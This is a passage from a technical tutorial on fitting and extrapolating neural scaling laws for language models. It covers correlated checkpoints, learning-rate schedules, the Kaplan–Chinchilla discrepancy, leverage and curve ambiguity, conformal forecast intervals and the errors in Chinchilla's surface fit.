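In the five-model example, suppose the tester plots twenty late checkpoints of each model, all tested on the same 400 items, with this correlation. The standard error of the exponent falls only from 0.043 to 0.041. But ordinary regression software treats the data as 100 independent points and reports a standard error below 0.01. An error of 0.04 in the exponent from ordinary sampling noise would then look highly significant.

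Checkpoints spread over a whole run give much more information about how loss changes with the amount of data, which varies within the run, than about the effect of model size, which is constant. A fit to five runs with separate terms for size and data can therefore have plenty of information about the data exponent but only five runs' worth about the size exponent.

A researcher can get realistic error bars by resampling whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints together. This bootstrap is crude with only five runs, for the reasons given earlier for resampling sizes, but it doesn't treat their 100 checkpoints as 100 independent observations. Cross-validation (fitting to part of the data and predicting the rest) should also hold out whole runs. If neighbouring checkpoints from one run are on both sides of the split, the prediction error will look too small.

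Correlated checkpoints can still improve forecasts. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. It tested each law by predicting the loss of the largest model in a family from smaller ones. Predictions were much more accurate when the fits included intermediate checkpoints than when they used only final ones.

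Part of the gain probably comes from having enough data to fit the curve. Their formula has five constants, but a family of four models trained on the same amount of text has only four final losses. Li and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. Intermediate checkpoints sometimes made their fits more stable, depending on other choices in the analysis.

The earliest checkpoints can make forecasts worse, because loss at the start of training is erratic and doesn't follow the later trend. For some model families, including Pythia and Meta's OPT, Choshen and colleagues found prediction errors above 15% when they used all checkpoints and 4–10% when they dropped those from the first 10 billion tokens. Dropping more made little difference. A fixed cutoff would not suit every study, since many small models train on fewer than 10 billion tokens.

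Choshen and colleagues also recommend spending a limited budget on training more model sizes instead of repeating sizes with different seeds, with five models as a safe minimum. One anomalous model can spoil a forecast, and they found that cross-validation didn't identify such models. They cite loss differences of up to 3.5% between seeds, far above the 0.1% that Ajroldi and colleagues measured for one small model, so the risk evidently varies a lot between training setups.

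If the scaling law is a straight line on log-log axes, two seeds at each of five evenly spaced sizes give a standard error for the exponent about 10% smaller than one seed at each of ten evenly spaced sizes over the same range, because more of the runs are at the extremes. Ten sizes are better for detecting a bend in the curve, but a researcher still needs some repeated seeds to tell a bend from training variation. A reasonable compromise is to use many sizes and repeat seeds at one or two of the smaller sizes.

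### Checkpoints before the learning rate has decayed

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which noticeably reduces the loss. The common cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole planned run. Halfway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so a checkpoint taken then has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point.

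A data-scaling curve will be too steep if it combines final checkpoints with intermediate ones whose learning rate has not decayed. Suppose the part of the loss that more data could remove is 0.400 at the end of a run, and its true exponent is 0.30. A separate run half as long, with its learning rate decayed by the end, would reach 0.492. If the halfway checkpoint of the original run is at 0.542 instead, the two points from that run give an exponent of 0.44.

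Training a separate model for every length avoids this but takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tested a method that needs less. It keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, called the cooldown. Researchers can save checkpoints from the constant phase and run a separate cooldown from each, so one long run produces finished models of several training lengths. For a model with 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of training matched the loss of a well-tuned cosine schedule. The finished models still share most of their training, so their errors remain correlated.

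Benchmark scores can also change during the cooldown. In the same paper, a one-billion-parameter model improved on some benchmarks but not others when the cooldown began. Checkpoints from before the cooldown can therefore mislead readers about which abilities improve with more data, and the same may be true of safety tests.

Lourie and colleagues used this branching method at eight points in each run. Decaying the learning rate reduced the squared error of their forecasts for the largest model by 98%. They compared decayed models with decayed ones and undecayed with undecayed, so the improvement came from more than avoiding a mix of the two.

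### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

Choices of this kind contributed to the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best model size for a given amount of training compute C grows as C^0.73. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study put the exponent at 0.50. Compute is roughly 6·N·D for N parameters and D tokens, so with ten times as much compute, a developer following Kaplan's law would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data, while one following the Chinchilla law would increase both by a factor of 3.2.

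Developers followed Kaplan's law for about two years and trained very large models on comparatively little text. Chinchilla then outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute. DeepMind suggested that Kaplan's group had gone wrong by not matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. The researchers first imitated Kaplan's setup on two datasets, then corrected it step by step:

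| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also decay the learning rate within each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan's group originally found 0.88, then adjusted for batch size to get 0.73. Decaying the learning rate barely changed the exponent, and the researchers reached the Chinchilla value without it. Decay did lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets. Models trained without decay can therefore be adequate for deciding how to divide compute between model size and data, but unsuitable for forecasting loss.

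The warmup, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises, had a larger effect. In Kaplan's setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. With a small compute budget, the best option was an unusually small model that could train on enough tokens to finish the warmup. The best size therefore started too low and appeared to grow too quickly with compute. The large fixed batch size caused a similar problem because small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

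These errors were not visible in the curve of loss against compute. Kaplan's setup made the losses at small budgets too high, but it also understated the compute by leaving out the output layer. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve almost matched the fully corrected one.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. In the Chinchilla formula, the best model size grows as C^a with

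a = β/(α + β)

Kaplan's group did not count the embedding parameters, which represent the items in the model's vocabulary. In very small models these make up most of the total, so the total grows only with the cube root of the non-embedding parameters. The size term of the loss therefore falls with exponent α/3 instead of α, and a becomes β/(α/3 + β). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, this raises a from 0.51 to 0.76. Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's full range of model sizes and found 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found a = 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

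The two papers agree that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause, but they disagree about how much each error contributed. Pearce and Song can explain Kaplan's adjusted 0.73 with the counting error alone. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* got a similar value, 0.72, only by combining the counting error with the long warmup. Pearce and Song's simulation starts from Chinchilla's fitted losses, so it could not have revealed a warmup problem in Kaplan's runs. The exact contributions remain unclear, but in both accounts the errors were largest for the smallest models.

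Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier diagnosis, because they judged the laws mainly by how accurately those laws predicted loss. Laws that use different definitions of size can predict loss about equally well and still imply different ways to allocate compute.

### Released models in place of a controlled series

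Safety researchers often can't train their own series of models, so they plot released ones. Most released chat models are post-trained, meaning developers have taught a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training can change a failure rate far more than model size does, and developers don't post-train every model the same way.

Suppose post-training halves the failure rate. In the five-model example, the fitted exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.40 if only the two largest models were post-trained, and falls to 0.10 if only the two smallest were. The measured rates are correct in both cases, but the fit wrongly treats the whole difference between models as an effect of size.

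Developers also choose which version to release, sometimes after safety tests. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates for the largest model, with failure rates that vary by 20% between seeds, and releases the one that does best on 400 items. If the other models are typical for their size, an outside tester using new items would get an exponent of about 0.28. The released model really is safer than average, so the plot describes the released models correctly but exaggerates the effect of size.

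Even the pretraining loss of published models varies greatly for reasons other than size. Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants of their scaling law differed greatly between model families. They also predicted the loss of the largest OPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, from a smaller model, using constants for model size from another study. The error was 15% when the smaller model had 30 billion parameters and 37% when it had 8.7 billion. Two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, released before and after its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, differed in loss by 40%.

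A separate intercept for each family removes differences that affect all its models equally:

log y = a_f − α·log N

Here a_f is the level of family f, and α is the same for all families. Only comparisons between models in the same family then affect the exponent, so a family with one model contributes nothing to it. Separate levels don't help if a developer post-trains its large and small models differently. Error bars should come from resampling whole families, because models from one developer share data and methods, much as checkpoints share a run. Twelve models from three developers may therefore provide little more than three independent observations of how failure rates change with size.

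Pretrained models from a controlled series avoid most of these problems, but they can't be used to study how size affects behaviour learned in post-training, such as refusing harmful requests. To study that, a researcher could apply one post-training recipe to the whole series, with several seeds at the smaller sizes, which take less compute. The recipe would still need tuning at each size, or small models could again perform worse than they would with suitable settings.

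The series of released models may be more relevant for predicting a developer's next release, since the next model will also go through post-training and selection. This forecast assumes that the developer's practices will keep changing with model size as they have so far.

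## Fitting curves to a handful of models

Even if a researcher picks comparable models and measures each one without bias, a forecast from only five models depends on a curve fitted to five noisy points and extrapolated well past the last one. The size of the forecast error depends on how strongly each point influences the curve and on how many different curves pass close to all the points.

### How far one point moves the forecast

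The forecast from a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weights depend only on the model sizes. If Y_j is the log measurement of model j and X_j its log size, the line's prediction at a new log size X* is

forecast = Ȳ + slope·(X* − X̄)

The slope equals Σ(X_j − X̄)Y_j / S, with S = Σ(X_j − X̄)² as before. (The Ȳ in the original formula drops out because the deviations X_j − X̄ add up to zero.) Substituting this slope gives, for K models,

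forecast = Σ h_j·Y_j, where h_j = 1/K + (X* − X̄)(X_j − X̄)/S

Statisticians call h_j the leverage of model j. Lourie and colleagues use it to calculate how a measurement error at one model size affects the forecast. If the log measurement is off by ε, the log forecast is off by h_j·ε.

In the five-model example, each model is four times the size of the one before. The log sizes, counted in fourfold steps, are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sixth model is at 6, and S is 10. The leverages, from the smallest model to the largest, are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A 10% overestimate of the largest model's failure rate therefore raises the forecast by 10%. The same overestimate for the smallest model makes the line steeper and lowers the forecast by about 6%, while for the middle model it raises the forecast by only 2%.

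The leverages always add up to 1, so an error that multiplies every failure rate by the same factor multiplies the forecast by that factor too. An error that grows steadily with log size keeps growing beyond the data. If it rises from zero for the smallest model to 10% for the largest, it reaches about 15% at the sixth model.

When the errors are independent with variances v_j, the variance of the log forecast is Σ h_j²·v_j. With 400 items per model, this gives the standard error of 0.29 from the section on noise, and the forecast of 0.020 has a 95% range of roughly 0.011 to 0.035. This range applies if the power law is exact and there is no training variation. The range for a new measurement of the sixth model on 400 items is wider, about 0.008 to 0.049 (3 to 19 failures), because the measurement adds its own noise.

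Nearly three-quarters of the forecast's variance comes from the largest model, so testing every model on the same number of items is inefficient. For a fixed total, the forecast is most precise when each model's number of items is proportional to |h_j|·√((1 − p)/p), where p is the model's failure rate. Out of 2,000 items, the largest model would get about 980, the second largest 490, the smallest 280, and the other two about 250 between them. This allocation narrows the forecast's range to 0.013 to 0.031. But the middle models, which would reveal a bend in the curve, get the fewest items.

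Leverage also grows with the distance of the extrapolation. For a model another 16 times larger, with 65,536 billion parameters, the largest measured model has a leverage of 1.4, and the 95% range widens from a factor of 1.75 in either direction to a factor of 2.2.

### Too many constants for the points

The degrees of freedom of a fit are the number of points minus the number of fitted constants. A straight line has two constants, so it passes exactly through any two points. This exact fit is no evidence that the relationship is linear, because a misfit can only appear with three or more points.

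A power law with a floor, y = E + A/N^α, has three constants. If three models are each r times the size of the one before, with measurements y₁, y₂ and y₃, the curve that passes through all of them has

α = ln[(y₁ − y₂)/(y₂ − y₃)] / ln r

E = (y₁·y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

The formulas work for almost any three falling values, provided the second drop is smaller than the first. If the models with 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters fail 32, 22 and 16 of their 400 items, the fitted floor is 0.0175 and the exponent is 0.37. If the middle model fails 23 items instead, the exponent is 0.18 and the floor is −0.021, which is impossible for a failure rate. If it fails 24, the two drops are equal and no curve of this form fits.

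R² would not help here, since it equals 1 for every curve that passes through all its points. The formula shows why a high R² says little even when there are a few points to spare:

R² = 1 − Σ(gap)² / Σ(Y − Ȳ)²

where each gap is the vertical distance from a point to the curve. The denominator is large whenever the quantity falls a long way, so any smoothly falling curve gets a high score. The straight line fitted earlier to the failure rates with an added 0.02 missed their levelling off, yet its R² is 0.998.

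### Irreducible error against the exponent

A curve with a high floor and a large exponent can closely match one with a low floor and a small exponent. For a loss L and a floor E, the downward slope on log-log axes is, as before,

s = α·(1 − E/L)

The data usually determine the level L and slope s well near the middle of the size range. Any value of E can match both there if α equals s/(1 − E/L). Only the curvature, s²·(E/L)/(1 − E/L), distinguishes one pair of E and α from another, and it is tiny when the slope is shallow.

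Suppose the loss in the middle of the range is 3.0 and the slope there is 0.05.

| Assumed irreducible error | Exponent | Loss at 10 times the middle size | Loss at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.67 | 2.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 2.69 | 2.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 2.71 | 2.35 |

If the models span a factor of 100 in size, the largest is 10 times the middle size. At that size, the last two curves differ by only 0.6%, which a careful experiment on pretraining loss could detect. But one curve reaches a loss of 2.25 at about 1,000 times the middle size, and the other at about 10,000 times.

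Ordinary noise can produce the same ambiguity in a failure rate. In the five-model example, suppose the largest model fails 18 items instead of 16, a difference of half a standard error, and the others match their true rates. A straight line forecasts 0.0225 for the sixth model. A curve with a floor forecasts 0.030, with a fitted exponent of 0.31 and a floor of 0.019, although the true failure rate has no floor. Lourie and colleagues suggest that fits with an unknown floor can behave much like straight-line fits, but in this example adding a floor raises the largest model's leverage from 1.0 to about 4.3 for small errors.

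When the true curve has a floor, fitting it without a constant term makes the estimated exponent far too low. For six Pythia models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that dropping the constant also made the squared error almost ten times as large.

More training runs at the same small sizes don't make estimates of the irreducible error reliable either. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of their four smallest sizes. The laws agreed well near the data, but their irreducible errors varied widely. According to the paper, estimates of this constant are unreliable until the loss begins to level off.

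The uncertainty can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers whose normalization layers, which rescale activations, came either before each main component (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at every size they explored. When each design had its own irreducible error, the fitted curves crossed beyond those sizes, and post-norm then had the lower predicted error. When the designs shared one irreducible error, pre-norm's predicted error stayed lower. They preferred pre-norm, mainly because it did better at the sizes they explored and post-norm was harder to tune. Assuming a shared irreducible error is reasonable if both designs could in principle learn the same text equally well, but the experiment could not test that assumption.

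Because the slope of a curve with a floor changes along its length, the exponent from a straight-line fit depends on which model sizes the researcher includes. For the five measured rates with the added 0.02, fitting the three smallest models gives an exponent of 0.21, and fitting the three largest gives 0.18. Zhao and Ren therefore treat an exponent as a description of one model family over the range of sizes used to fit it.

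There is little direct evidence on this point for language models, but exponents do vary within a single study even when the fit includes a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reanalysed the Chinchilla runs and fitted a separate data curve for each model size. The exponents mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas a single formula fitted to all the runs gave 0.37. In the paper's own small transformers, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, depending on how much data the models had seen. Some of this spread must be noise, since each curve is fitted to only part of the runs and its floor is estimated separately. A simple check is to refit the law without the smallest models and see whether the exponent moves by more than its standard error.

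### Power laws, logarithms and curves that level off

Over one or two orders of magnitude, quite different formulas can produce nearly the same points. The table shows the expected failures out of 400 items under three curves, for the models with 16, 64 and 256 billion parameters. The power law is the true curve. The logarithm, which falls by the same amount with each fourfold increase in size, is the least-squares fit to the true rates. The curve with a floor passes through 32, 22 and 16 failures.

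| Parameters (billions) | Power law | Logarithm | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| 64 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | −0.5 | 10.2 |
| 65,536 | 4.0 | −16.5 | 8.2 |

At the three measured sizes, the power law differs from each of the other curves by less than one failure. At larger sizes, one curve falls towards zero, another stays above 7 failures however large the model, and the logarithm eventually gives a negative number of failures, which is impossible. The logarithm therefore can't hold at all sizes, but it could still describe the measured range.

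Testing a wider range of model sizes is a better way to tell the curves apart than adding test items. To distinguish the logarithm from the power law by the bend at the middle model, the tester would need about 27,000 items per model for the difference to reach twice its standard error. At one billion parameters, the same logarithm predicts 48 failures in 400 items and the power law predicts 64, a gap of more than two standard errors.

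When a researcher compares two formulas by how closely they fit, both should have the same number of constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared a power law with a floor to an exponential curve, a + b·e^(−cx), each with three constants. For two-layer transformers trained on ordinary text, the power law's squared error was 11 times smaller across model sizes and 53 times smaller across amounts of data. This is good evidence against an exponential, but an exponential flattens so abruptly that it is easy to outperform. The comparison doesn't exclude a logarithm or a power law whose exponent changes partway.

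If one formula has more constants than another, the comparison needs to penalize the extra ones. The corrected Akaike criterion, a standard choice for small samples, adds a term with K − k − 1 in the denominator, where K is the number of models and k counts the fitted constants and the noise variance. A power law with a floor has three constants, so k = 4. With five models, the denominator is zero and the criterion is undefined, so five models are too few for this comparison.

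With more data, the best test is to fit each formula to the smaller models and predict the larger ones. Bryant and Liu did this on nine sets of training runs in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). They proposed a law with eight constants, three more than Chinchilla's, which levels off at both ends and allows for overfitting when a model trains repeatedly on little data. They point out that the extra constants guarantee a closer fit to the runs used for fitting, so they judged the law by its predictions for the runs with the most compute or the most data. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests.

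In one of the two comparisons the new law lost, it fitted the full set of runs more closely than an older law designed for repeated data but extrapolated less well. The runs were of small models trained on children's stories, and the typical log error across all of them was 0.076 for the new law and 0.085 for the older one. When Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most compute, the new law's error was 0.183 and the older law's was 0.079. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds out runs at random, also favoured the new law. On the Chinchilla runs, it favoured the older law, although the new law extrapolated better.

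Random hold-outs are a misleading test of extrapolation because most held-out runs lie between runs that remain in the fit. The same weakness affects a recommendation in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* to replace the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network. The network nearly halved the squared error on randomly held-out Chinchilla runs, which makes it a good choice for filling gaps in a grid of experiments but isn't evidence that it would accurately predict the loss of a larger model.

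Extra constants can help only if the data separate their effects. Bryant and Liu merged two of the eight-constant law's exponents into one and got equal or better predictions on most of the published language-model runs. On their own experiments, which varied the number of repetitions independently, the same change made most predictions much worse.

### Equally good fits with different forecasts

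Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far apart the forecasts of nearly equivalent fits can be. They began with ten synthetic points covering a factor of 10,000 in training compute. The points followed a power law whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33 partway, with 2% noise. They designed this curve so that several power laws with a floor would fit well. Two such laws had a misfit (the quantity minimised in fitting) within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, they differed 74.6-fold in the predicted compute needed for a given loss. Across all the laws within 1% of the lowest misfit, the predicted loss at that point ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

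Such a small difference in misfit is not statistically meaningful. For least squares with normal noise, the 95% confidence region for k constants contains every fit whose sum of squares is at most

1 + k·F/(K − k)

times the minimum, where F comes from a standard table. With ten points and three constants, this is about 2.9, so the data would not rule out a law that fitted considerably worse than either of these two.

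The usual fitting method starts from a grid of initial guesses, improves each in small steps and reports only the best result, without showing how much better another fit might be. Mlodozeniec and Frei replaced this with a branch-and-bound search, which can rule out whole regions of parameter values at once. Their method rewrites each term A/N^α as C·r^x, where r is e^(−α) and x is the log of N relative to the smallest model. Raising E, C or r then never lowers the predicted loss at any model size in the data.

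This makes it easy to check a box, meaning a range of values for each constant. Setting all the constants to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction the box allows for each data point, and setting them all to their highest gives the highest. If a measurement lies outside those limits, every law in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the nearer limit. Adding up these minimum misses gives a lower bound on the misfit of any law in the box. The algorithm discards boxes whose bound is worse than the best fit found so far and splits the others in half. It stops when no remaining box could improve the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

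A second search finds the range of forecasts by examining boxes in order of their most extreme prediction at the target size. It discards boxes that fit too badly and stops at the first one that lies entirely within the tolerance. Finding each end of the range took less than a minute for a law with three constants. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of constants, and the forecast search was too slow for five-constant laws at tight tolerances.

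Mlodozeniec and Frei combined the standard fit with a local search for alternative laws on four real sets of 81 to 149 training runs, including those from Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute used, laws that fitted at least as well as the standard one differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The true ranges could be wider, since a local search can miss the extremes.

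These figures partly reflect poor optimization. The branch-and-bound search showed that the standard fits had misfits 2% to 180% above the minimum. Under the least-squares formula, an acceptable fit to 123 runs with five constants can have a misfit only about 10% above the minimum, so some of the alternatives might fail a stricter comparison. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the standard misfit gives large errors less weight than a sum of squares does. Better optimization would narrow the ranges by an unknown amount. The distance is also extreme, and a factor of 100 in compute can correspond to a modest difference in loss once the curves are nearly flat.

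The analysis treats the measured losses as fixed. Using a different random seed for each run would change these losses and shift the whole set of acceptable laws.

### Forecast intervals

A bootstrap covers that other part of the uncertainty, because it resamples the data and refits the curve each time. But Bryant and Liu point out that the spread of the refitted curves is too narrow for a forecast. It leaves out the new model's own noise and any error in the formula, since every curve uses the same formula. With more training runs, the curves can converge on the wrong forecast.

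In one example, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to small image classifiers, many of them trained repeatedly on very little data, and used it to predict the results of the runs with the most compute. The typical log error was 0.331, or roughly 40%, and it varied only from 0.328 to 0.334 across 200 resampled data sets. Unlike the bootstrap behind Chinchilla's original confidence intervals, this one worked as intended, but the formula could not represent overfitting.

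Conformal prediction bases the interval on actual forecasting errors. Bryant and Liu sort the runs along the direction of extrapolation, for example by training compute. They fit the law to the lowest 40% of runs, predict all the others and record each error as ln(predicted/observed). They then move the cut up by 5% of the runs, refit and record again, until it passes 85%. If q₅ and q₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded errors, a forecast L̂ gets the 90% interval

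L̂·e^(−q₉₅) to L̂·e^(−q₅)

The interval can be asymmetric. If nearly all the trial forecasts were between 2% too low and 6% too high, the interval runs from about 6% below the new forecast to 2% above it. This at least partly corrects for a formula that consistently overestimates large runs, which no bootstrap would do.

The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the recorded ones. Extrapolation makes this assumption less plausible, because the trial forecasts usually cover shorter distances than the real one. The Chinchilla runs that Mlodozeniec and Frei used span a factor of 500 in compute, so a trial forecast 300-fold ahead would have to start from the few smallest runs. A change in the curve beyond the data, or in how developers train their models, would not appear in the recorded errors. The trial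 forecasts also reuse many of the same runs, so a thousand recorded errors contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

A handful of models yields too few errors for the method. A 90% interval with 5% in each tail needs at least 19 recorded errors, but the five-model example yields only six: three from a line through the two smallest models, two from a line through the smallest three, and one from a line through the smallest four. Only two of the six are for a model two steps beyond the fit, as the sixth model is. Even if all six were exchangeable, an interval from the lowest to the highest would have only 71% coverage.

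### Short extrapolations from a known formula

Laws with few constants can predict well a short distance beyond the data, where the competing curves still give similar predictions. The laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted to their well-tuned small models predicted the losses of models eight times as large with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. In Bryant and Liu's tests, the five-constant Chinchilla formula had a typical error of about 2% for the most compute-intensive tenth of Chinchilla's own runs. The error was 9% to 10% on runs that reused their data heavily and on runs that imitated Kaplan's training setup, so an unsuitable formula can predict poorly even a short distance beyond the data.

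How many points a researcher needs also depends on whether the formula is already known. In *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) studied how pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, changes the error of image classifiers. He used 4,301 measurements on one family of networks and 274 on another to find and check a formula relating error to depth, width, amount of data and share of weights kept. Once he had the formula, he needed far fewer measurements to fit its constants for a new setting.

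Five models can be enough to estimate the two constants of a scaling law if others have already established its form for the same quantity and a similar range of sizes. Researchers have thousands of runs to use in establishing that form for pretraining loss. But when they study a new probe score or failure rate, they usually have to use the same five points both to choose the formula and to estimate its constants.

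## Errors made by the fitting method: the Chinchilla laws

A faulty fitting method can produce the wrong law even from measurements as precise as pretraining loss. The best-documented case is the Chinchilla study. Outside researchers recovered much of its data and found that one of its three estimates came from an optimizer that had stopped too soon. Another of the study's methods, which many developers have since adopted, gives slightly wrong answers even on perfect data.

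### Three estimates of the best model size

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models to find how to divide a compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D. They assumed that the best model size grows as C^a and estimated a in three ways.

For the envelope method, the researchers trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. They picked the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, then fitted a power law to the selected models, which gave a = 0.50.

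The parabola method fixes nine compute budgets. Within a budget, larger models train on fewer tokens, so a plot of loss against log N is U-shaped. The researchers fitted a parabola to each plot and took the model size at the parabola's lowest point as the best for that budget. They then fitted a line through the nine results and got a = 0.49.

The surface fit estimated all five constants of L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β at once and calculated a as β/(α + β), which gave 0.46. It minimized the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a few bad runs can't dominate the fit.

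Hoffmann and colleagues considered the three results comparable. They attributed the lower value to a slight bend in the relationship between compute and best model size, and to the Huber loss treating low-budget runs as outliers. But the gap matters at large budgets. For the compute DeepMind had spent on its earlier model Gopher, the surface fit gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters. Chinchilla, the model they trained with that budget, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

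### The replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the surface fit without access to the original data. They reconstructed 245 runs from a figure in the original paper that showed each run as a coloured dot, converting the dots' positions and colours into model sizes, compute and losses (accurate to within about 0.01). They excluded five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the other 240.

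| Constant | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The original paper's 80% confidence interval for *a* ran from 0.454 to 0.455. With 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, the published precision would have required 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000.

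Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original lead authors, confirmed the cause after the first version of the replication appeared. The code had averaged the Huber losses over the runs, although the formula in the paper sums them. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it shrinks the improvement from each step, and an optimizer stops when the improvements become too small. With the study's settings, a run whose loss the curve missed by 1% added only about 0.00001 to the sum. Dividing by several hundred runs made the remaining improvements so small that the optimizer stopped early.

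In every bootstrap refit, the constants again hardly moved from their starting values, so the refits gave very similar estimates and the confidence interval was implausibly narrow.

Rounding caused a separate error. The text of the paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. For a typical 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term 13% too large, because D^0.0049 is 1.13. That adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, roughly 15 times the standard deviation between seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured for their small model. If the paper had counted tokens in billions and scaled B to match, the same rounding would have changed the data term by only 2%.

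Restoring the missing digits removes most of the difference in how well the two laws fit. The remaining difference is hard to see on a plot, but it changes the ratio of training tokens to parameters recommended to developers. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants imply about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla's own ratio.

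For Gopher's budget, the refitted law gives a best size of about 72 billion parameters. It also predicts that a 40-billion-parameter model would have had a loss only 0.003 higher, because loss changes little with model size near the optimum. The mistake looks larger in terms of compute, since the best split between parameters and training tokens would have reached the same loss as the 40-billion-parameter model with about 11% less compute.

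The refit is less certain than its standard errors suggest. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, β rose from 0.37 to 0.45. The formula then gives a = 0.57, although their table still lists 0.512. The earlier fits by Czech and colleagues to 217 of the runs imply 0.56 or 0.57. These values are two to three standard errors above 0.513, so the choice of runs affects the estimate more than the bootstrap standard errors suggest. Even without the outliers, the data are compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

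By 2024, researchers had used the faulty constants to weigh training costs against the cost of running a model, to estimate carbon footprints and to argue that developers might run out of text. Besiroglu and colleagues list these studies, along with several by their own organization, Epoch AI, that also used the constants. The 20-token rule did not depend on those constants. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work reproduced the rule and found it robust to sizable perturbations.

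### Why a parabola misses the best size

The parabola method needs no elaborate optimizer, which helps explain why Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and others adopted it. Czech and colleagues showed that it is biased even when the losses contain no noise and follow the Chinchilla formula exactly.

To see why, fix the budget and let w be the natural log of a model's size divided by the true best size, so that w = 0 at the optimum. The token count is then proportional to e^(−w). At the optimum the slope is zero, which requires α·A/N^α and β·B/D^β to be equal. If k is their common value, the loss along the valley is

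L(w) = E + k·[e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β]

and its Taylor expansion begins

L(w) ≈ constant + k·[(α + β)·w²/2 + (β² − α²)·w³/6]

The squared term alone is a parabola with its lowest point in the right place. The cubic term vanishes if α = β. Otherwise it makes one side of the curve steeper than the other, and because the fitted parabola must be symmetric, its lowest point shifts towards the gentler side.

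For 15 model sizes spaced evenly on a log scale from 1/r to r times the true best size, the lowest point of the least-squares parabola is at about

w = 0.114·(α − β)·(ln r)²

With the rounded Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 and r = 16, w is 0.052. The recommended model is about 5% too large and the recommended number of tokens about 5% too small, which matches the error in Czech and colleagues' simulation. With r = 8, which is closer to real experiments, the token error is 2.9%. It grows to 14% when the exponents are 0.465 and 0.155, an imbalance at the upper end of what researchers have reported.

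Because the formula for w does not contain C, the method gets the best model size wrong by the same factor at every compute budget. The exponent a is therefore right and only the intercept is wrong, but a developer needs both to choose a model size.

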